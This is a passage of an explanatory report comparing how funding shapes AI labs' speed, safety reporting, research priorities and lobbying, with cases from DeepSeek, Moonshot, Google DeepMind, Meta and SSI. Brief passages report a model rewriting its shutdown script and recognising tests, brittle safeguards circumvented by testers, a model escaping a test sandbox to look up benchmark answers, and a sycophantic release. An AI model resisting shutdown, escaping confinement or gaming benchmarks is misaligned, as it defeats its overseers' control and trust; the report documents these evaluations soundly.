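Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI brought the GPT-4o launch forward to get ahead of a Google announcement and cut months of planned safety tests to a week. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. OpenAI denies causing Raine's death.

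Testing can get shorter without getting worse, because automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks. Experts still need time, though, to discover dangers that nobody has written a test for. More time might not have prevented the sycophantic update of April 2025, because testers noticed the problem before the launch and OpenAI released the model anyway.

On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic, a competitor of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, had delayed its next frontier training run until at least January 2027. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model in their work. Both measures slow development inside the company but do not guarantee outside testers more time before a public release.

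## Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence as comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on outside investors and face strong competitors, so we cannot tell from their histories which pressure hurries them more. Four other laboratories are funded in different ways. Google funds Google DeepMind from its profits, Meta funds its models from advertising revenue, and a Chinese hedge fund funded DeepSeek until 2026. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has nothing to sell, has raised billions of dollars from venture firms and technology companies. If venture money were the main cause of haste and product focus, SSI should be the most hurried of the four and Google DeepMind among the most patient.

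| Laboratory | Who pays | Who decides | Main releases | What it publishes about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google, from its profits | Google's management, whose founders hold about half the votes | AlphaFold, the Gemini models | A risk framework and reports on major models, sometimes late |
| Meta | Meta, from advertising | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Llama with open weights, then closed Muse models | A risk framework and model reports |
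| DeepSeek | A hedge fund, then outside investors as well | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | Models with open weights | Technical reports and one outside evaluation it paid for |
| SSI | Venture firms, Alphabet and Nvidia | Ilya Sutskever, its chief executive, under private voting terms | No product on sale as of July 2026 | Almost nothing |

### Google DeepMind before and after ChatGPT

DeepMind started in London in 2010 with venture money, and its investors exited in 2014, when Google bought the company for a reported £400 million. For most of the next decade, Google let it work much like a research institute. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's best-known system, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins, and co-founder Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. DeepMind gave away predictions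 for about 200 million proteins, data that a venture fund would have struggled to turn into an exit.

DeepMind's founders wanted legal independence as well as money. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over a new structure, at one point resembling a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind had little bargaining power, since Google already owned it and paid for its computers. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had legal control in 2023 but depended on outside funding.

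Google began to move faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 it announced its own chatbot, Bard, which made a factual error in an advert. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, and CNBC reported that employees called the launch "rushed" on an internal message board. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI." The combined laboratory, led by Hassabis, released the first Gemini models that December.

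Google then fell behind on its safety reports. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, a short document on a model's abilities and risks, 22 days later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had held the card back because the release was "experimental." In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

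The dispute is over whether making a model available as an experimental version counts as releasing it. The public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and any dangerous capability would have been just as dangerous under an experimental label. Google could argue that early users help find a model's faults before the final version. It published a report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities in November 2025, the same month it launched that model, so it could evidently report sooner than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

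### Meta's turn from open research

Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes, so other shareholders cannot overrule him. In October 2025 he told them that spending on AI would rise sharply. Meta's shares fell 11 percent the next day, but he went ahead with the increase.

Meta cut jobs in long-term AI research even though it did not rely on investors to fund that work. Its research laboratory, FAIR, opened in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. FAIR published most of its results and created PyTorch, software that much of the industry uses to train models. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division. That October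 it cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its next large models. LeCun announced his departure a month later.

Meta also changed its mind about giving models away. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg defended the open release of Llama's weights by writing that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." Free models suited an advertising company. Outsiders improved the models, OpenAI found it harder to charge high prices, and Meta ran less risk of one day depending on a competitor's model. A year later, citing safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark without its weights and said that it hoped to open later versions.

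Safety is one possible reason for the change. Another is that Meta now spends far more on each model and has less reason to give the results to competitors. Zuckerberg's statements are not enough to determine how much each reason mattered.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to stop developing a model if it cannot reduce a critical risk of cyberattack or of chemical or biological weapons. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and adverts to show them. Advertising therefore gives Meta the same reason as OpenAI to want frequent use, even though no venture investors are involved.

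### DeepSeek's rising costs

Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had founded that trades using computer models. DeepSeek became famous for low costs. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, and DeepSeek acknowledged some of these omissions. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and let anyone download the weights and use them commercially. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day because investors feared that laboratories would need fewer chips.

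DeepSeek no longer runs on a small budget. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the company spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. Revenue in the same period was 475 million yuan, and the net loss was 715 million. The loss is much smaller than the infrastructure spending, probably because accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years.

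As its costs rose, DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. In June 2026 it closed a round of roughly 50 billion yuan, of which Liang personally supplied 20 billion (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Venture firms, including IDG Capital, and a state AI fund also took part (孔, 2026, *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*).

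The terms heavily favoured Liang. 黄 reports that most outside investors bought in through a partnership he controls, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. They accepted these terms because demand for the shares far exceeded supply. One Hong Kong investor told the Financial Times about receiving offers to invest through eight different channels.

DeepSeek raised a second round within months of the first. It has not disclosed the amount, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan, and company records show a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after the investment, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The new investors' partnership holds 17.3 percent of the company. Tencent and funds backed by CATL were again the largest contributors, and two state-controlled telephone companies,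 China Mobile and China Telecom, also invested.

DeepSeek's investors now also have the prospect of an exit through a public listing. The company planned to hire Yan Wentao, a venture capital partner, as its first finance chief, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). 孔 cites reports that DeepSeek aims to file for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and complete it in 2027.

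DeepSeek has continued to release model weights and technical reports since it began raising money in April. This is a weak test of its investors' influence, because they have no votes and could hardly have forced a change in a few months. Public shareholders may press harder for closed models, especially if revenue stays so far below spending.

### DeepSeek's safety record

DeepSeek went years without outside investors, but it was not a leader in safety reporting. It released R1 in January 2025 without a safety assessment and published one only in September, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed paper on the model.

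DeepSeek's most thorough outside evaluation came in November 2026. The company paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the August version of its V4 Pro model, and agreed not to review or block the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the model is much safer than the April version and that its dangerous capabilities are below those of the best open models. The model can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it cannot on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target.

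Concordia AI ran its tests with and without guardrails, the extra filters a company can place around a model. V4 Pro rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of relevant tests without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI urges caution about these results because the model often showed signs of recognising that the shutdown test was a test. V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers tried to get around its safety training.

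The gap between the two settings matters more for DeepSeek than for a closed laboratory, because anyone who downloads V4 Pro can run it without filters, while OpenAI can keep its filters running on its own servers. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that the American research group FAR.AI had also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle. A month before Concordia AI published its results, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's latest model, including the ability to disable shutdown software.

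DeepSeek deserves some credit for paying for a report that it could not edit. But the report came out more than three months after the date in the tested version's name, so many users already had the model by then. Tencent arranged outside tests of its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot, another Chinese lab that publishes its weights, has relied on outside investors from the start. 孔 reports that it was recently valued at about $50 billion and plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. A simple theory of investor pressure would predict that such a company publishes the highest scores it can get.

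In October 2026 Moonshot instead removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
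| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot gave up first place, ahead of DeepSeek, on this test, and the share of tasks its model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. The sacrifice was still modest, since the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3 and remains a much better hacking tool. On a test of coding agents, which matters more to paying customers, it scored 65.7 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

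Removing hacking material from the training data suits an open model better than adding a filter, because users can switch a filter off. A determined attacker could still train the downloaded model on that material, which would take money and skill, but far less than building a model from scratch.

Moonshot also had business reasons for the cuts. In July, British and American government institutes had examined K3's hacking ability, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That month the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A scandal over a cyberattack could have ruined a listing planned for the following spring. Investors might therefore have welcomed the cuts, so the case shows that a venture-backed firm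 can make a visible sacrifice for safety, at least when the sacrifice is small and the alternative is risky for the business.

### Safe Superintelligence and the wait for a product

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said it would build only a safe AI more capable than people, and sell nothing until it had done so. Its founders wrote that their business model kept the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures."

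SSI raised $1 billion on that promise in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, from venture firms including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks and joined by Alphabet and Nvidia, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in those seven months, although it had no customers.

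Nvidia made the third known investment in SSI in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that both companies called the investment "substantial" and neither gave the amount. Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported a figure of $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). That figure is credible but unconfirmed.

SSI's total is less certain. The three known investments add up to $8 billion. 智东西 cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion raised before Nvidia's deal. If that is right, SSI raised about $4 billion in rounds it never announced, and its total is near $12 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also gives $7 billion, but it is unclear whether that includes Nvidia's money.

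SSI's plan has become less firm. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, either because superintelligence could take a long time or because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. In July 2026 SSI still had no revenue and no plan to sell products soon. A month later Globes wrote that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected a first model within days.

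That article is weak evidence of a change. It gives no source for the investors' pressure, mixes Baker's remark with speculation by outside experts, and notes that Sutskever had said nothing. Releasing a model also would not necessarily mean selling it. Venture firms did let SSI go two years without a product, which few would have done for a less famous founder.

SSI is in no hurry to release products, but it still wants to advance capability quickly. It said it would use Nvidia's money to increase its compute tenfold within a year because its research was now "worth scaling." The deal resembles the circular deals described earlier, since Nvidia also supplies the chips. SSI had previously relied mainly on chips from Google, whose parent was one of its shareholders.

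Safe Superintelligence publishes almost nothing about its research, so outsiders cannot check whether having no customers has led to safer methods. Google DeepMind's reports have come late, but they contain results that critics can examine.

### What the four laboratories have in common

Google and Meta show that a laboratory can become hasty without venture investors, and Safe Superintelligence suggests that such investors do not always demand a product quickly. These cases are evidence against venture money being the main cause of haste, but it may still add to existing pressures.

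Changes within one laboratory are better evidence than differences between several, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Google owned and funded DeepMind both before and after ChatGPT, but from late 2022 a competitor had a popular product that might replace Google's search engine. Google then merged its laboratories, rushed out a chatbot and concentrated on Gemini. The timing strongly suggests that competition changed its behaviour, although by 2022 AI models had also become good enough to sell, which would have encouraged more product work anyway.

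DeepSeek is the reverse case, a laboratory that gained outside investors in 2026 and continued to release open models. But its costs and the competition it faced changed in the same months, and its investors had hardly any rights.

Four firms are too few for a general rule, and they differ in much more than funding. Google and Meta have billions of users. DeepSeek works under Chinese law and American limits on chip exports. Powerful founders run Meta, DeepSeek and SSI, so their preferences could explain choices that look like effects of funding. Google and Meta also have public shareholders, who sold Google stock within a day in response to Bard's mistake, so neither company is entirely free of investor pressure. SSI's investors had already agreed to wait, so they may be a poor guide to how others would behave.

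All four labs compete for researchers and chips, and all but Safe Superintelligence compete for users. Every frontier lab has rivals, so there is no example of how any of these funding sources would affect a lab in a less competitive market.

### How open models lower the returns on closed ones

DeepSeek and Moonshot put pressure on other laboratories even when they earn little themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training. If several such companies compete, the price of access falls towards the cost of computing.

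Suppose a closed laboratory spends $10 billion a year on training. It charges $10 for a long coding task that costs $4 in computing, and sells two billion of them a year. Then someone releases an open model that is nearly as good, and other companies offer the same task for $5. The laboratory can keep its price and lose customers, or cut its price.

| Response | Tasks sold | Revenue | Computing cost | Profit after training |
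|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open model | 2.0bn | $20bn | $8bn | +$2bn |
| Keeps its price, loses a quarter of its sales | 1.5bn | $15bn | $6bn | −$1bn |
| Cuts its price to $7, keeps its sales | 2.0bn | $14bn | $8bn | −$4bn |
| Cuts its price to $7, sales double | 4.0bn | $28bn | $16bn | +$2bn |

Lower prices therefore hurt investors unless usage grows a lot. In this example, sales must double to restore the original profit. Profit also depends on how soon open models catch up. Before the open model appeared, the laboratory earned $1 billion a month above its computing costs, so it needed ten months to recover the cost of training. If open models catch up after six months, it must either train another expensive model to stay ahead or accept a loss on the first.

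A lower sale price for the winner can also sharply reduce a venture fund's returns. If the one big winner in the earlier example of twenty start-ups had sold for $2 billion instead of $5 billion, the fund would have collected $155 million instead of $305 million. The limited partners would have received $144 million for their $100 million after ten years, instead of $264 million, and the managers' share of the profit would have fallen from $41 million to $11 million.

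This worry became common after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* warned that limited partners might lose patience even if "the grand slams are downgraded to doubles." Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had signed a public letter supporting open models. Axios suggests they expect these models to increase demand for what they sell or back. Nvidia and Microsoft also own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so cheap models can hurt one part of their business while helping another.

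The closed laboratories have so far kept growing despite competition from DeepSeek. Axios had described DeepSeek's arrival in early 2025 as a possible "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on frontier laboratories. It now concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic have released much more powerful models and hugely increased their revenue. Many customers evidently pay more for the best model, particularly when a mistake costs more than the computing. Total use has also grown fast enough to make up for lower prices on older models.

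The price competition that DeepSeek helped start now also works against it. 黄 writes that OpenAI, Alibaba's cloud business and others have cut their prices sharply and largely erased DeepSeek's price advantage. DeepSeek's new investors valued it at more than 600 billion yuan even though it gives its main product away, and they will need it to offer something else that customers cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.

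## Which research and which start-ups get funded

Customers will pay more for a better model, so research that improves a model can pay for itself. Research on how chatbots affect their users is harder to sell, and its results might embarrass the company that funded it. If commercial funding influences AI work, we would expect companies to publish less on questions like that, and start-ups to build what customers will buy even when something else would do more good. Several groups of researchers have looked for this pattern by counting papers, models and companies.

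### Industry's share of AI research

Companies and universities did similar amounts of AI research until the early 2000s. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far companies had since pulled ahead. About 70 percent of people with AI doctorates were taking jobs in industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier, according to Eastwood's summary, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Companies' models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones, and companies made 96 percent of the largest models. Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, as much as American civilian agencies allocated to AI research in 2021.

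Newer figures on companies' role in AI research are more mixed. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities made only one on their own, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. But universities wrote 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies only 11.5 percent. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

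That fall could mean that academics are regaining influence, or that companies now keep their best work private. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, which fits the second explanation. The citation figures are provisional because papers from 2024 are still collecting citations.

Universities have at least regained some researchers. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went to academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The share going to industry fell from 77 percent to just under 63 percent, according to the blog post *AI in Academia*.

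Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. More organizations publish research on them than build them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies. Google and Microsoft each published more papers than any university.

Companies may also influence what other researchers work on. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. Papers with industry funding had more influence on later work and increasingly cited one another. This could let a few companies set the agenda for the whole field, although researchers may cite these papers simply because well-equipped laboratories produce useful results.

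### Which safety questions companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people are using a product. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit, which gives these totals:

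| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI research | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

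These topics made up about 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on chatbot addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Companies' safety research dealt mostly with testing and with alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Universities produced most of the research on bias.

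Accuracy is an exception. Companies devoted about 1.6 percent of their papers to it, twice the universities' share, but their share for misinformation was about a third of the universities'. A customer who pays for a coding assistant notices when the code fails, while misinformation mostly harms people who are not the company's customers. The difference is consistent with companies studying the problems that cost them sales, but the numbers are small.

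Besides commercial incentives, Strauss and colleagues point to another possible cause, which is the belief, common in AI safety research, that the greatest danger comes from powerful models acting on their own. That belief would lead even a laboratory with no customers to favour alignment research. Universities also neglected the risks that arise when people use AI products, perhaps because companies hold the usage records and rarely share them.

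The keyword search may also have missed relevant work. For example, OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared heavy and light users of ChatGPT, a topic closely related to addiction.

### Limits on publishing

Counts of published papers leave out research that companies hold back. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune (2026).

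A six-month delay does limited harm if the paper then appears. The more serious allegation is that DeepMind held back research because of its findings. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says it withheld work in which Google's models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding the work on OpenAI is surprising, since Google might have wanted to publicise a competitor's faults. Perhaps it feared that OpenAI would do the same to Google.

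Google researchers published the Transformer paper in 2017, introducing the design behind ChatGPT and most of its competitors. Everyone else gained a great deal from the paper, but Google had good commercial reasons to regret publishing it. One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

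According to joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that its process saves researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's published research fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024. This supports the scientists' account, but the fall may also reflect DeepMind's shift from pure research towards its Gemini products. Meta later made a similar shift towards products when it cut jobs in long-term research.

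Tighter rules may drive researchers away. Zeki, a firm that studies AI talent, told Fortune that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with the new restrictions. But a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, which also guard their trade secrets, so many probably left for other reasons.

Some limits cover what employees can say as well as what they can publish in papers. Wilkins reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) that DeepMind staff in London object to contract terms that restrict what they tell the public about AI. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones. Staff want it to change the older contracts too, since even an unenforced clause could discourage a cautious employee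 from speaking.

Outside evaluators face similar pressure. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). METR still published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report that same month, so Anthropic evidently could not or did not suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

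### Which tasks start-ups automate

Y Combinator, an American programme for very young companies, typically invests $500,000 in a start-up for 7 percent of its shares. It publishes a description of every company it backs, so researchers can compare what founders are building with what people want.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an AI system to do a task for them completely. The survey first prompted them to think about whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well existing systems could do each task. Shao and colleagues used the two ratings to sort the tasks into four zones:

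| Zone | Do workers want automation? | Can AI do it? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | Not yet | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | Not yet | 12.6% |

Shao and colleagues identified 1,723 AI companies in Y Combinator's list and used an OpenAI model to judge which task or tasks each company's product was meant for. Forty-one percent of the matches between companies and tasks fell in the "red light" and "low priority" zones, where workers do not want automation. They describe this as a mismatch between investment and workers' wishes.

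The table supports the weaker conclusion that founders appear neither to follow workers' wishes nor to go against them. The two unwanted zones contain 44.2 percent of the tasks, so founders choosing at random would have picked tasks in those zones slightly more often than Y Combinator's companies did. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between zones.

Most of the tasks matched to start-ups belong to software development and business analysis, so few companies are working on many of the tasks that workers would gladly hand over. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation also accounted for only 1.26 percent of the use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in the winter of 2024–25. This may be because suitable products were lacking or because people in those jobs had not yet tried AI.

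The zones are also fairly rough. About 56 percent of tasks are classed as wanted, but only 46 percent scored above the midpoint of the scale, so workers must have been lukewarm about some of the tasks classed as wanted. People who did the same task often disagreed, and differences between tasks explained only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings. But the shares in each zone barely changed when Shao and colleagues kept only the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings.

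AI has also improved greatly since the experts rated the tasks in early 2025, so many tasks in the bottom two rows probably now belong in the top two. And because the study counts companies rather than money, a start-up with $500,000 counts as much as one with $500 million.

In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024) used the same programme to measure which jobs start-ups are trying to automate. They paired almost 1,000 of its AI companies with 1,016 occupations and used Meta's Llama 3 model to judge whether each company's product could replace an essential task of each job. Each job got a score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more companies were judged able to do this. General office clerks scored highest, while judges and children's surgeons were near the bottom.

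Database administrators scored about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05, even though the two jobs require similar mental abilities and score almost equally on an older, ability-based index of exposure to AI. Fenoaltea and colleagues suggest that start-ups avoid work where mistakes have serious consequences or where people want a human to be accountable. The method may exaggerate the gap, because software that helps a lawyer without replacing an essential task does not raise the score.

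A simpler explanation for both studies' findings is that employers buy most of the software people use at work, so a start-up needs a product that employers will pay for. Employees' opinions matter mainly if they affect the purchase. Founders also find software companies easy to understand as customers, since many founders have worked at one.

Start-ups are not necessarily building the wrong things, because workers' wishes leave out everyone else who depends on the work. A clerk who enjoys processing benefit claims may not want software to do it, but the software might get claimants their money a week sooner. Another clerk might gladly hand the same job to a program that wrongly rejects people. The survey measures something that investors tend to overlook, but a full account of social value must also include customers, taxpayers and people looking for work.

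### Safety work that customers will buy

Some kinds of safety work attract venture capital easily. In the third quarter of 2026, AI security companies accounted for more than one in three seed deals among American cybersecurity start-ups, according to the investment firm DataTribe, which used PitchBook data (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). Most of these companies are developing ways to secure AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

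Investors can also recover their money if another company buys the start-up. In July the security company Cyera announced a $1 billion deal to buy Oasis Security, partly to gain technology for protecting AI agents.

DataTribe's figure counts deals, so it does not show how much money these companies raised, and seed rounds are small. Any total for AI safety would also depend heavily on which companies are included. Including Safe Superintelligence would add billions, far more than a large number of seed deals combined, but its investors are paying for an attempt to build superintelligence.

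Safety work sells best to buyers who would themselves bear the losses from a failure. A bank will pay to stop criminals from hijacking its AI agent because the bank's own money is at risk. A developer may pay for tests that reassure customers or regulators, but it also chooses the tester, which gives the tester a reason to be lenient. DeepSeek gave up its right to review or block Concordia AI's findings, but a less confident client could have refused.

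Other useful work has no obvious buyer. Suppose researchers want to follow 10,000 chatbot users for two years to learn which features make people dependent. The study would cost $20 million, and developers could use the results to prevent $500 million of harm. A start-up would struggle to sell the results, because once one developer changed its chatbot, the others could copy the change without paying.

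A large developer might not pay for the study either, even though it would be worth 25 times its cost to the public. A developer with a fifth of all users could prevent $100 million of harm by acting on the results. But if it recovered only a tenth of that through higher prices and more loyal customers, it would earn back just $10 million of the study's $20 million cost. It could lose much more if people responded by using chatbots less, or if injured users cited the findings in court.

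In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) attributes a shortage of safety research partly to high upfront costs and to benefits that spill over to competitors. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the remedy he proposes, but his explanation for the shortage does not depend on insurance. Governments and charities can fund research like the chatbot study, but they would still need data from the companies. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving approved researchers access to records of how people use AI products, with legal protection for those who share and study them.

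Companies already publish a lot of safety research that competitors can copy, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that they simply neglect it. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of company papers on generative AI and 12 percent of university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Some company research is also unflattering. Anthropic has published studies of sycophancy, and OpenAI explained in detail how it came to release a model that flattered its users.

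Publishing also has commercial benefits, since it helps a laboratory recruit scientists and reassure customers. Alignment research often makes a model both safer and more useful, and Strauss and colleagues note that it helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. A laboratory can therefore profit from publishing alignment research even after competitors copy it. It would gain much less from publishing a study showing that its most popular features make people dependent.

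## Venture investors' spending on AI legislation and elections

A government can require safety work that no customer will pay for, such as independent tests before a model's release. Such rules cost companies money, so investors and laboratories spend heavily to influence them. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of those groups want lighter regulation and others want more.

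### Who gains from which rules

Suppose a venture firm's funds own 10 percent of each of 200 AI start-ups, which are together worth $100 billion. A law that lowers the start-ups' value by 1 percent costs the average one $5 million, too little to justify paying for a national campaign. The same law costs the funds $100 million, including about $20 million that their managers would have received as carried interest. An investor with many holdings therefore has a stronger reason to lobby than the average company it invests in.

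The same investor gains from uniform rules. If each start-up spent $50,000 a year on lawyers for every law that applies to it, ten different state laws would cost the 200 companies $100 million a year, compared with $10 million for one national law.

A laboratory can gain from stricter rules if it already follows them, or if its competitors would find them harder to follow. Anthropic says it cannot adopt the most expensive safeguards alone, and a law that required them of every company would remove the competitive disadvantage of adopting them. Large companies also bear fixed costs more easily. A $20 million compliance bill is about 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that earns $68 billion a year, but more than 3 percent for one that earns $600 million. A law that creates demand for AI testing or insurance directly benefits investors in the companies that provide it.

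### SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

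Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the investors' opposition. They argued that a developer cannot foresee what strangers will do with its model, so the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from publishing model weights. This, they said, would hurt start-ups that build on free models, even if the law never applied to them. In a letter signed by more than a hundred start-ups, Y Combinator also warned that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models could amount to a ban on open models.

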